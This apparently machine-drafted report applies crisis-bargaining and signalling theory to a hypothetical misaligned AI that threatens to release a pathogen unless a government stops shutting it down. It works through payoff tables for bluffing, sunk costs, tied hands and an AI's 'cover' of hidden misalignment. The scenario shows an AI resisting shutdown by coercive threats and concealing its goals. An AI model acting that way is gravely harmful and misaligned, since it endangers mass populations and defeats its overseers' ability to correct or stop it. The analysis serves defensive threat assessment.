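# Costly Signals and Cheap Talk in Pathogen Threats by a Misaligned AI

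## What a government must judge when an AI threatens to release a pathogen

Crisis bargaining is bargaining under the threat of force in which each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Political scientists developed the theory for confrontations between states, in which one government threatens war and another has to decide how seriously to take the threat. The theory also fits a situation that no government is publicly known to have faced. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it or run it, might threaten to release a pathogen unless a government meets its demands. The government would then have to judge whether the AI was bluffing.

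A government that dismisses a real threat may bring on a pandemic, while one that gives in to a bluff gives up something it could have kept, possibly its control over the AI, and shows the AI that threats work.

### Where the scenario comes from

The researcher Carl Shulman described such a threat in a 2023 podcast interview, which Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. People who discover that AIs are misbehaving can destroy the server farms the AIs run on, but Shulman asked whether a government would still do so after the AIs had shown that they could kill most of its citizens and most people elsewhere. He argued that governments and such AIs would be in a position like that of the nuclear superpowers under mutually assured destruction, where each side hesitates to strike because the other can destroy it.

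Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that governments should recognize that the AI wants to be left alone so that it can take over, and that losing most of the population might be better than losing power for good. Shulman answered that leaders would be comparing certain death now with a chance to go on, to try to catch up, or to accept promises of good treatment, which might be true but would be very hard to verify. He described the threat as a starting bargaining position that would hold off many of the countermeasures people might otherwise take, but he did not think it would win the AI everything.

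Much depends on the assumption of "certain death". Shulman supposes that the AI has demonstrated its weapon, and both he and Patel then reason as if the AI would release the pathogen if defied. If it might back down instead, leaders must choose between conceding and risking a release, and the probability of a release matters a great deal.

An analyst has to estimate those odds by reasoning from incentives, because news coverage up to September 2026 appears to contain no case of an AI threatening to release a pathogen. The nearest reports are about simulated tests and human misuse. NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* (2026) recounts blackmail attempts by models in simulated tests, though its headline overstates them. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) covers possible misuse by human users.

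### Ability, resolve and the reason to lie

A threat is credible to the extent that its target expects the sender to carry it out if defied. This depends on the sender's ability to carry out the threat and on its resolve, which is its willingness to do so if defied. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the risk of release. If there is a 50% chance that an AI has a usable pathogen, and a 20% chance that an AI that had one would release it when defied, then defiance carries a 10% chance of release. Biologists and intelligence officers have to estimate the first probability, while signalling theory helps most with the second.

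A government cannot find out whether an AI can and will carry out its threat simply by asking it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states have the same problem with each other. His larger question was why rational leaders ever fight, since fighting destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure that it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fully rational leaders can disagree this way only if they hold private information, meaning that each knows something about its own forces or will that the other does not.

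Fearon argues that ignorance can lead to war because each state has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. Otherwise, the two states could simply tell each other. In his simple bargaining model, the second state can announce anything it likes, without penalty, before the first state chooses how much to demand. If some announcement would persuade the first state to demand less, the second does best to make it however willing it is to fight, so the first learns nothing from hearing it. Leaving aside cases in which the first state picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the second state had said nothing.

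In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but a bluff would have sounded the same, and the warning made little impression in Berlin. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fearon's other example, the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, is about ability. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not close that gap by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI with a real weapon could face the same trade-off, because proof detailed enough to convince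 a government might also help that government prepare. So a refusal to prove ability is weaker evidence of a bluff than it looks.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks these judgments would be harder with an AI than with a foreign state. He applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals opposed to humanity's, reason strategically and hold roughly human-level power. He expects information failures, in which the two sides disagree about who would win, to be unusually likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. AI systems are also hard to interpret. Their strategies emerge from an optimisation process rather than a designer's instructions, so people have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, and its behaviour in tests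 may not carry over to new surroundings. There is also no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from.

Goldstein argues that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data, though he recognizes that two sides facing a hard question could instead be equally unsure. He says that people who regard AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100%. He adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when there is already so much uncertainty.

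Nearly all of this is about ability. The extension to resolve is an inference, though not a long one. An analyst who studies a foreign leader can draw on the leader's career, the politics at home and an ordinary human wish to stay alive, and much of that is missing here. Shulman notes in the Patel interview that an AI may not mind the destruction of individual copies of itself, in which case the fear of retaliation that restrains a nuclear power might restrain it less. (Goldstein also worries about AIs whose power grows quickly, a problem for whether any bargain would last.)

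The bargaining model assumes that the sender weighs consequences. If an AI would release the pathogen whatever the government did, its "threat" would be closer to a forecast, and concessions would achieve nothing.

### What the AI is asking for

A threat works by making the victim expect harm. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim must know what the sender wants and must believe that the harm depends on how the victim responds. The demand therefore affects how believable the threat is, even when the weapon stays the same.

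If an AI threatens to release a pathogen to back the demand "Do not shut me down", it is making a deterrent threat, meant to keep the government from doing something. If the demand is "Give me this", the threat is compellent, meant to make the government do something. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and said the two kinds of threat differ in timing and in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road has made his threat and can wait, since the other driver now decides whether they collide. A driver who wants to make a parked car move has a harder job, because he has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, while still leaving the other driver time to move.

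A threat meant to deter can wait indefinitely, but one meant to compel action needs a deadline. The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. An instruction to do nothing is also clearer than an instruction to act, which leaves open how much to do and for how long.

Schelling argues that a trip-wire can threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because it never goes off if the threat works. A man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is in a weaker position, since nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Compellence works better with pressure that the sender can apply gradually and stop when the target complies, as in a blockade. A pandemic is poorly suited to this. Other things equal, an analyst should therefore find an AI more believable when it threatens release to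 prevent its own shutdown than when it threatens release to obtain, say, a new data centre.

A real demand may not stay purely deterrent or purely compellent. A government can restrict an AI by degrees, and a threat against "shutdown" may not make clear which restriction would trigger it. Schelling observes that most commitments are ambiguous in detail and that adversaries probe them for this reason. The same demand can also come to give the AI more over time. In Shulman's version, the AI asks only that nobody interfere, which has the form of a deterrent threat, but it is meanwhile building infrastructure that could survive without humans, so the government concedes more every month it complies.

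Any threat also needs an assurance, the promise that the harm will not follow if the target meets the demand. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. A deterrent assurance becomes more credible over time, because the AI keeps its promise each day that the government holds back and the AI does nothing. A compellent assurance must also cover the next demand, and the AI can hardly show in advance that it will make none. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem.

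### Words and costs

If free announcements reveal nothing about resolve, something else has to. Fearon's answer is that an informative signal must be costly in such a way that a less resolved sender might not wish to send it. A costly signal, in short, is an act that a bluffing sender would find too expensive to copy. It can take two forms, which Fearon separated in a later article of 1997:

- A sunk cost is a cost that the sender pays when it sends the signal and loses whatever happens next, as when a state spends money on mobilising troops.
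- Tied hands are a cost that falls on the sender only if the target defies it and it then backs down, as when a leader has staked her standing with voters on a public ultimatum.

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. The bare statement "I will release it" is cheap talk.

Costly signals can make a crisis clearer but also more dangerous. Fearon notes that the acts that best show resolve are often those that create a real risk of war, because a resolved state fears that risk less than an irresolute one does. A government that challenges an AI to prove it is serious might therefore prompt it to do something that makes a release more likely.

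### The case, and the arithmetic of belief

The whole analysis uses one hypothetical case. An AI runs on servers that a government can reach. Officials have found it working against its operators and intend to shut it down. The AI sends them a message saying that it will release a pathogen if they shut it down and will not if they leave it running. The officials know that the message is genuine, and their specialists put the chance that the AI could carry out a release at 50%. The case also assumes that the AI could still choose whether to release the pathogen once the shutdown had begun, since otherwise there would be no resolve to judge.

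The officials do not know which of two types of AI sent the message. One type would release the pathogen if shut down, and the other would back down. Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at anything the AI has done, the officials see a 50% chance that it has the weapon and, if it does, a 20% chance that it is the first type. The chance that a shutdown leads to a release is then 10%. That would be a terrible risk with a severe pandemic, but it is not enough to justify giving in, since the officials also need to know whether giving in would lower the risk.

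Bayes' rule tells them how to revise the 20% as evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, one chance that the AI would release against four that it would back down. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the AI would release the pathogen rather than back down, before and after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the AI would release the pathogen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the AI would back down.

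Suppose the AI does something costly. The analysts judge that an AI of the first type would do this 60% of the time and a bluffer 20% of the time, and that the act reveals nothing new about the AI's ability. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that the AI is of the first type rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or from 20% to about 43%. The chance that a shutdown leads to a release rises from 10% to about 21%.

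A resolved AI and a bluffer both want the government to leave them running, so both would send the threatening message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4 however frightening the wording. Economists call this pooling, which means that both types act alike and the government learns nothing from the act about which type it faces. When the types act differently, they separate, and the government can learn something. The 60-and-20 act above separates them only in part, since some bluffers would also do it and some resolved AIs would not.

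The rule also applies to things that don't happen. If the AI had the opportunity for that same costly act and let it pass, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half. The odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. An analyst who ignores what the AI could have done but didn't will drift towards believing the threat.

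## How sunk costs and tied hands separate real threats from bluffs

The 60% and 20% in the last calculation were arbitrary. An analyst assessing a threat would want a reason to think a resolved AI would perform a given act and a bluffer would not. Finding one requires working out what each would gain from the act, as political scientists have done for states.

### Fearon's two games

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) analysed one game for sunk costs and one for tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) quotes a further condition from Fearon's definition, that incurring a sunk cost must not change the relative value of fighting and giving way.

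The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the same sequence of moves for both games. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, and each knows only how much it values the thing itself, not how much the other does. The defender chooses how large a signal to send. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender decides whether to fight.

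Fearon looked for the equilibria of these games. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, and each side's beliefs fit what the other does. One of his two main results is that leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning they never pay or stake a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. The other is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

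Fearon points out that the first result does not hold everywhere, so an analyst cannot assume that every costly signal from an AI settles the question of its resolve. The reasoning that rules out bluffing in his games seems plausible, yet some real leaders do bluff, and he leaves this as a puzzle. A simpler version of the games, with only two types of defender, helps show where the reasoning works and where it fails.

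### The AI as defender

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) provides such a version. The paper is about deterrence between states, and its main proposal concerns signalling rules that a state fixes in advance, but it also solves the ordinary case in which the defender has fixed no rule. It does not discuss misaligned AI, so the mapping used here is this report's adaptation.

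In this adaptation, the AI is the defender, protecting its own continued operation, and the government is the challenger. The government challenges by beginning the shutdown. The AI then either fights by releasing the pathogen or backs down by letting the shutdown go ahead. For now, we assume that the AI certainly has a usable weapon. The numbers, in arbitrary units, are the ones the paper uses to illustrate its results.

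| Quantity | Value | Meaning in the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's value, weak type | 0.8 | What continued operation is worth to an AI that would back down |
| Defender's value, resolved type | 3 | What it is worth to an AI that would release |
| p | 0.6 | Chance that the AI keeps running if it releases |
| Defender's cost of conflict | 1.5 | What a release costs the AI itself |
| Challenger's cost of conflict | 0.4 | What a release costs the government |
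| Challenger's value | 0 to 2.5, all equally likely | What shutting the AI down is worth to the government, which only the government knows |

If the government leaves the AI running, the AI keeps the full value of its operation. If the AI accepts the shutdown, it gets zero. If it releases the pathogen, it gets p times its value, minus 1.5. For the resolved type, release yields 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3, which is poor but better than the zero from shutdown, so it would release. For the weak type, release yields 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02, so it would accept the shutdown.

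The government has its own sum to do. Write v for the value it puts on shutting the AI down and μ for its belief that the AI is resolved. A shutdown brings it v if the AI backs down, and 0.4v − 0.4 if the AI releases, because the shutdown then succeeds only 40% of the time and the release does its damage either way. Leaving the AI alone brings zero. The government should therefore go ahead when

v > 0.4μ / (1 − 0.6μ)

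If the government is sure that the AI is weak, the right-hand side is zero and the government always goes ahead with the shutdown. If it is sure that the AI is resolved, the right-hand side is 1, so it holds back only if v is below 1. Since v could be anything from 0 to 2.5, the government has a 40% chance of holding back against an AI that has proved its resolve. The other 60% of the time, it wants the shutdown enough to accept a release.

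### The price of stopping a bluffer

Suppose the AI can send a sunk-cost signal and the government will take it as proof of resolve. A weak AI that copies the signal has a 40% chance of keeping something worth 0.8 to it. If the government goes ahead anyway, the weak AI backs down and gets nothing. Copying is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so a weak AI gains nothing by copying a signal that costs at least that much.

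A resolved AI has more to gain. It gets 3 if the government holds back, against 0.3 if it has to release, so a 40% chance of being left alone is worth 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 to it. Any cost between 0.32 and 1.08 would deter the weak AI without deterring the resolved one, and the resolved AI does best to choose the cheapest. It then pays 0.32 every time, whether or not the government holds back. (In the paper's own illustration, costs can rise only in steps of 0.1, on which the cheapest sufficient signal would be 0.4. The figure of 0.32 comes from the paper's general formula and assumes a finer scale.)

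With tied hands, the weak AI that copies the signal still has a 40% chance of keeping 0.8, but now it also has a 60% chance of losing whatever it has staked, because it will back down if the government goes ahead. Copying stops being worthwhile when

0.6 × stake = 0.4 × 0.8

which gives a stake of 8/15, or about 0.53. The stake has to be larger than the sunk cost because a bluffer would lose it only some of the time.

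In equilibrium, neither type of AI loses the stake, because the weak AI doesn't send the signal and the resolved AI sends it but would release the pathogen if challenged rather than back down. The resolved AI's expected payoff is 1.38, compared with 1.06 when it has to sink 0.32. This illustrates Fearon's second result, since both signals give the government the same information but only the sunk-cost signal lowers the sender's payoff. A signal can therefore be perfectly informative even when the AI has visibly given up nothing to send it.

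Either signal completely separates resolved AIs from bluffers. A government that initially puts the chance that the AI is resolved at 20% raises its estimate to 100% if it sees the signal and lowers it to zero if it does not. But a government that values the shutdown at more than 1 will go ahead even if it knows the AI is resolved, and the AI will then release the pathogen. With either signal, the chance of a release is 12%, which is the 20% chance that the AI is resolved multiplied by the 60% chance that the government goes ahead.

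Sawada and colleagues also have to rule out an equilibrium in which officials assume that costly acts by an AI mean nothing. No AI would then bother with one, so officials would never see anything to correct their view. The paper excludes this equilibrium with a standard restriction called the D1 criterion. Roughly, officials must attribute an unexpected signal to the type of AI that would find it worth sending under a wider range of responses. Here that is the resolved AI, which gains 2.7 when the government holds back, compared with only 0.8 for the weak AI. The restriction is reasonable, but real officials who have never seen an AI send such a signal might not reason that way, and the AI might not expect them to.

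### When bluffing returns

The paper's second illustration changes only the government's value for the shutdown, which now lies between 0 and 1.5, so governments are generally less eager. In both illustrations, the largest stake the AI can create is 0.6. That stopped bluffing in the first, where a stake of 8/15 was enough.

An AI that has proved its resolve now has a two-thirds chance of being left alone, which also makes bluffing more valuable. The sunk cost needed to stop imitation rises to 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53. The stake needed to stop it rises much further, to 1.6, because a bluffer would now lose the stake only a third of the time.

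But a weak AI would become willing to release before the stake gets that high. Releasing loses it 1.02, so once it has staked more than that on following through, backing down is worse for it than releasing. It would also choose to take on such a stake if it could, since a two-thirds chance of keeping 0.8 outweighs a one-third chance of losing 1.02. If stakes of that size were available, both types would take them on and release if challenged, so the signal would not show which type the AI had been at the start.

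With sunk costs, only an AI that was already resolved releases the pathogen, but with very large stakes every AI releases it if the government goes ahead. This is the source of the extra risk of war in Fearon's second result.

The cap of 0.6 rules that out, and it also leaves the stake too small to deter bluffers. If the government took a stake of 0.6 as proof, a weak AI would expect to gain 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.33, by copying it. Every weak AI would then copy it, so the stake would prove nothing, and a government whose belief began at one half would stay there. At that belief, the government holds back only about 19% of the time, and a weak AI that copied the signal would lose about 0.33 on average. In equilibrium, the weak AI therefore copies only some of the time. Economists call this partial bluffing a semi-separating equilibrium.

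The arithmetic runs backwards from the bluffer's indifference. A weak AI is willing to mix only if bluffing and staying silent are equally good, and silence is worth zero. If d is the chance that the government holds back after seeing the signal, then

0.8 × d = 0.6 × (1 − d)

so d is 3/7, or about 43%. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1.5, the government holds back 43% of the time if it acts only when v is above 9/14, or about 0.64. Putting 9/14 into the government's rule and solving for μ gives 9/11. So after seeing the signal, the government must believe with probability 9/11, or about 82%, that the AI is resolved.

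Bayes' rule then gives the rate at which weak AIs send the signal. A belief of 9/11 that the AI is resolved is equivalent to odds of 9 to 2. If the government started with a belief of one half, the likelihood ratio must have been 4.5. Resolved AIs always send the signal, so weak ones must send it 1/4.5 = 2/9 of the time, or about 22%. Sawada and colleagues don't state the 9/11 or the 2/9, but both follow from their formulas.

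With the prior of 20% from the hypothetical case, the odds have to rise from 1:4 to 9:2. That takes a likelihood ratio of 18, so weak AIs bluff only about 6% of the time. The belief after the signal is still 82%, because it depends on the size of the stake compared with what a bluffer would gain. A more sceptical government faces fewer bluffs, because a bluff that nobody is inclined to believe isn't worth the risk, and it should give the signals it does see as much weight as a more credulous government would. If the government's prior is already above 9/11, weak AIs always copy the signal and the government learns nothing from it.

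All of this requires the AI to know roughly how sceptical the government is. If the AI misjudged that scepticism, it would bluff too often or too rarely, and the government would be wrong to settle on 82%.

The table gives the chance that the crisis ends in a release, on the same assumptions.

| | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First case, sunk cost or stake | 12% | 30% |
| Second case, sunk cost of 0.53 | 7% | 17% |
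| Second case, stake capped at 0.6 | 11% | 29% |
| Second case, stake above 1.02 available | 33% | 33% |

The third row is higher than the second because governments that doubt the threat sometimes risk a shutdown. A government that values the shutdown at 0.8 would not shut down an AI it knew was resolved. If it is only 82% sure, it goes ahead, and most of the time the AI was not bluffing.

Fearon's ranking of the two signals also changes when stakes are small. With the stake capped at 0.6, a resolved AI expects about 1.46 from staking and 1.57 from sinking 0.53, so it prefers the sunk cost. Sawada and colleagues prove that, when the feasible stake is small enough, sunk costs give the defender a higher expected payoff unless the prior probability that it is resolved is already very high, which with these numbers means above about 85%. How large a stake an AI could create is a separate question,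 and even for states the evidence on the size of audience costs is mixed.

### A worse weapon makes bluffing more attractive

In the illustration, the government's cost of conflict is only 0.4, while the shutdown may be worth as much as 2.5 to it. That cost might suit a border dispute, but it looks far too low for a severe pandemic.

If the government's cost in the first case rises from 0.4 to 1, with everything else unchanged, even the most eager government would hold back from an AI it knew to be resolved. The sunk cost needed to stop imitation then rises from 0.32 to 0.8, the full value of continued operation to the weak type. A stake of 0.6, which separated the types completely before, no longer does. By the same steps as before, the government's belief that the AI is resolved is 15/23, or about 65%, after the signal. At a prior of one half, weak AIs bluff about 53% of the time.

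A government threatened with a terrible harm will give in even if the harm is unlikely, so even a doubtful bluff has a good chance of working. An analyst should therefore demand more costly signals as the threatened harm grows. In practice, frightened officials will probably be inclined to do the opposite and act on whatever evidence they have.

The government still shouldn't ignore the threat, because a 65% belief that an AI would cause a severe pandemic could easily justify holding back. It should weigh the scale of the harm when deciding what to do, but it would be a mistake to count that harm again as evidence that the AI is sincere.

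### What "resolved" demands of an AI

The model needs at least one type of AI that would rather release than be shut down. The condition for such a type to exist is simple:

p × value of continued operation > cost of a release to the AI

With a value of 3 and a cost of 1.5, p must be above 0.5. Below that, even the AI that cares most about continuing to run gets a negative payoff from releasing the pathogen, so it would let the shutdown happen.

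In that situation, no sunk cost, however large, shows that the threat is real. Sawada and colleagues note that burning money has no value as a signal when neither type would fight. It might still show that the AI values its survival highly, but the money is already spent when the shutdown begins, so releasing the pathogen is as bad a choice as it was before. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes the general point that sunk costs can convey information but cannot commit anyone to carrying out a threat, because they cannot affect the last decision.

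A stake in following through can make a threat real, which a sunk cost can't. If p is 0.4, the AI that values survival at 3 loses 0.3 by releasing. If it had staked slightly more than 0.3 on not backing down, it would lose less by releasing than by backing down, and the threat would be real. The AI that values survival at 0.8 would need a stake of more than 1.18. When p is low, an analyst can set aside most of what the AI has spent and concentrate on what it would lose by backing down.

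In the original model, p is the chance of winning a war, in which armies fight directly over territory. A pathogen does nothing directly to keep a server running. It harms people over days and weeks, whereas officials who can reach the machines might switch them off in minutes. If the shutdown has already begun when the AI decides, as in the hypothetical case, it is hard to see how a release would rescue it. That suggests p is low here, which gives the government a good reason to doubt a threat whose only purpose is survival.

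This reason is not conclusive. The 1.5 stands for everything the AI would lose by releasing the pathogen, including the people who maintain the machines it runs on and anything else it cares about. A misaligned AI might care about very little of this, and one about to lose everything may not count the loss of its human maintainers at all. If the loss were 0.3 instead of 1.5, the AI that values survival at 3 would release at any p above 0.1. If p were still 0.6, even the "weak" type would release, and there would be no bluffers to identify.

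The AI might also want something other than its own survival. It could expect a release to help other copies or other AIs, or it could prefer a world with fewer people. The model's payoffs don't account for either motive, and either could make an AI resolved when the formula suggests it would back down. An analyst who finds that p is low has ruled out only one motive for releasing, though it is the one the AI's demand suggests.

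### Signals that do two things, and silence

Real signals rarely take the pure forms these games assume. Fearon, quoted by Quek, wrote that there are "few examples of the pure case" of sinking costs. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) found almost no clear-cut examples in the mainstream literature. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money but also makes a state more likely to win.

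The mixture changes Fearon's first result. Slantchev modelled a crisis in which both sides can mobilise, where mobilising is expensive whatever happens and also improves the odds in a war. In his model, bluffing is possible in equilibrium, unlike with either pure signal. If an AI spent resources on something that would also help it survive a release, the analyst would have to record two changes. The expense is some evidence of how much the AI values its survival. The improved odds raise p, and may mean that an AI that would have backed down no longer would.

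Quek adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs arise in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs have already been incurred, but the sender can partly recover them by carrying out the threat. An AI could incur either kind, and neither fits the two simple cases above.

There are also more than two types of AI, so a real estimate would need to cover a range of them, although two are enough to show the logic. Fearon's games let the defender's value vary continuously, and Slantchev's model does the same for the state that wants to take the territory. With many types, an observed cost can at best rule out those that would not have found it worth bearing, and the rest may still respond quite differently to a partial shutdown or a delay.

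An AI's silence is harder to interpret than the two-type model suggests. In that model, sending no costly signal reveals weakness with certainty, and the government always goes ahead. In a separate model of crisis bargaining, Slantchev finds that a strong actor may pretend to be weak so that its opponent is unprepared if fighting breaks out, even though it also wants to look strong to get a better deal. The absence of a costly signal is then ambiguous. The political scientist Noam Reich goes further with a rival theory, dynamic screening, in which resolved states do not use sunk costs or audience costs at all. Neither argument makes silence evidence of resolve on its own, but both are reasons to lower the estimate of a silent AI's resolve by less than the two-type model would.

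### An AI that may have no weapon

The model so far assumes that the AI certainly has a usable pathogen. In the hypothetical case, the specialists put the chance at only 50%, and this uncertainty is a bigger problem for sunk costs as a signal than anything else the model leaves out.

An AI might value survival at 3, like the resolved type, but have no weapon. In the first case, proof of resolve gives a 40% chance of being left alone. If the government goes ahead anyway, the unarmed AI gets nothing, because it has no weapon to release. Being believed is therefore worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to it. The armed, resolved AI gains only 0.4 × (3 − 0.3) = 1.08, because it would still get 0.3 by releasing. Since the unarmed AI gains more from being believed, it would accept any sunk cost that the armed AI would. Burning resources can show that an AI badly wants to survive, but not that it has a weapon.

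A stake can still work, but it has to be much bigger. The unarmed AI cannot follow through, so it would lose the stake every time the government went ahead. Bluffing stops being worthwhile when 0.6 × stake equals 1.2, so the stake must be 2, nearly four times the 8/15 that was enough before. An act that only an armed AI could perform would separate armed from unarmed AIs without so large a stake, though an AI might have reasons to withhold such proof.

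Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, explain why doubt about strength is a deeper problem than doubt about preferences. If both sides agree on who would win a war and are unsure only how much the other minds fighting, a mediator could propose a compromise that both would accept however much they mind fighting. If they are unsure who would win, there may be no such compromise. A strong side needs a larger share to stay peaceful, and a weak side will exaggerate its strength to get the same share unless claiming more also means accepting a greater risk of war. In that case, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even with a binding treaty.

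## Pricing what the AI has already given up

An AI that threatens to release a pathogen may already have lost something before officials read its message. It may have destroyed money, dropped another plan or revealed itself. The loss is evidence of resolve only if a bluffer would not have accepted it, so an analyst needs to estimate how large the loss was for this particular AI and how much a bluffer would have gained by being believed. In the first worked example, a bluffer would have accepted any loss up to 0.32 to pass for a resolved AI, so a smaller loss would not have been evidence of resolve.

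### What a loss is worth to an AI

The dollar value of a sacrifice is a poor guide to how much the AI has lost. Suppose the AI destroys $10 million in cryptocurrency to show that it is serious. If it stole the money last week and could steal as much again next week, it has lost about a week's work. Likewise, an AI with more processors than it can use loses little by giving up the spare ones, while one that has to ration them must drop work it values.

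An AI facing shutdown gives up even less by destroying its money. If officials will certainly switch it off unless it persuades them, and it would lose the money then anyway, it has no reason to save it. A bluffer that destroys the money is no worse off if the bluff fails than if it had kept quiet, and if the bluff succeeds it keeps running with less money. The sacrifice would deter a bluffer only if it removed nearly everything that made running worthwhile. The AI does have a reason to save money that would outlast the shutdown, for instance if other copies of the AI could spend it on something the AI cares about.

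Time is harder to value as a sacrifice because delay can help either side. An AI that gives the government a week to answer gives officials a week to prepare, which is a sacrifice if it could have acted at once. But if the AI is growing stronger, as in Shulman's scenario, it gains from a delay that looks like restraint. Long effort also shows less sacrifice from an AI than from a person, since many copies working in parallel might do a year's work in days.

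An AI might also reveal another scheme and abandon it. The analyst would want to know whether the scheme was going to work and whether the AI could restart it after the crisis. If the scheme was already failing or could be restarted, the AI has given up very little.

A resolved AI may make no sacrifice if it expects officials to believe it on other grounds. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To showed in *Too cool for school?* (2002) that when receivers have other, imperfect information about senders, middling senders may send a costly signal to distinguish themselves from poor ones, while the best senders do not.

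### The value of staying hidden

A misaligned AI that nobody suspects has cover, meaning that people treat it as if it shared their goals, give it work, and don't try to shut it down. Openly threatening to release a pathogen ends this. Even officials who doubt that the weapon exists then know that the AI is misaligned, and the AI can't undo this by withdrawing the threat. The lost cover is therefore a sunk cost, and the threat is cheap talk only if the AI had no cover left to lose.

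Suppose that an AI would back down if defied, so that a failed bluff brings it nothing. It does better by bluffing than by staying hidden when

chance of concession × gain from concession > value of staying hidden

Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the AI, in arbitrary units, its chance of getting one by bluffing is 0.2, and its cover is worth 4. Bluffing is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 4, so the AI stays silent. If officials then order it shut down, the value of its cover falls to 0.5. Bluffing is still worth 2, which is now more than the cover is worth, so the AI sends the threat even though its weapon and resolve haven't changed.

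The value of cover is easier to estimate as a chance of success. If staying hidden could eventually win the AI the same prize of 10, then cover worth 4 means a 40% chance of winning it undetected, and cover worth 0.5 means a 5% chance. The bluffer compares this chance with the 20% chance that a threat would work.

A resolved AI has more reason to threaten than a bluffer, because it also gains from carrying out the threat. Suppose a release would be worth 3 to it. Threatening is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, so it would give up cover worth 4 when a bluffer would not. A threat from an AI that well hidden would be strong evidence of resolve. When cover is worth only 0.5, both types send the threat, so the government can't use it to tell which type it faces.

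If cover is worth more than 4.4, neither type would threaten. A government that has received no threats could therefore still have a resolved, misaligned AI on its servers.

The 0.2 chance of a concession also depends on what officials believe. If they decide that any AI willing to expose itself must be serious, they will concede more often, and bluffing becomes more attractive. Losing cover worth 4 deters a bluffer only while the chance of a concession is below 0.4. A government facing a severe pandemic might well concede more often than that, so lost cover is better treated as partial evidence of a serious threat than as proof.

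In the hypothetical case, officials had caught the AI working against its operators before it sent its message, so most of its cover was already gone. It may still have had a little to lose, because officials might have treated the earlier behaviour as a fault they could repair, or kept trusting other copies of the same system. A threat to kill large numbers of people would rule out both. An open threat therefore always involves some loss for the AI, though in this case the loss is small.

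The weight a threat deserves depends on how much the AI valued its cover when it sent the threat. An AI that didn't know officials had found it out would have believed it was giving up a great deal, so its threat deserves more weight than the officials' own knowledge would suggest. Officials can also give a threat too much weight. An AI that nobody suspects may know that its operators will replace it next month, so it loses little by exposing itself. An analyst should therefore find out what the AI knew, and when, before deciding how much it was giving up.

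### Four kinds of cost

Pure sunk costs are rare among states, and *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* suggests a reason. A government that could waste money to signal resolve can usually spend it on something useful instead, such as improving its chance of winning or paying some of the cost of a war in advance. An AI would have the same choice.

Quek sorts the possibilities by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does later. This report adds the AI examples in the table as illustrations.

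| Kind of cost | When the AI pays | Does following through change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Before the government responds | No | The AI permanently deletes research it values |
| Reducible | Before the government responds | Yes, the AI recovers some or all of it by following through | The AI pays for backup power that it would need only after a release |
| Instalment | Later, over time | No | The AI leaves half its processors idle for as long as the dispute lasts |
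| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the AI pays only if it backs down | The AI pledges an asset that it forfeits if it is defied and does nothing |

Instalments can easily outweigh the first payment. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. He cites $384 million as the cost of building the special facilities at all existing airbases combined, and roughly estimates that maintaining a single base costs $260 million a year. But a sender may be able to stop the instalments. An AI that has idled its processors can restart them, so the analyst should count only the instalments that the AI can't easily escape.

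Reducible costs deserve more attention than they get. Suppose the AI gives up 0.32 and recovers all of it if it releases the pathogen. A bluffer never releases, so it loses the whole 0.32, just as it would with a sunk cost, which makes the signal equally convincing. A resolved AI loses the 0.32 only when the government holds back. With the numbers from the first worked example, its expected payoff is about 1.25, compared with 1.06 for the sunk cost.

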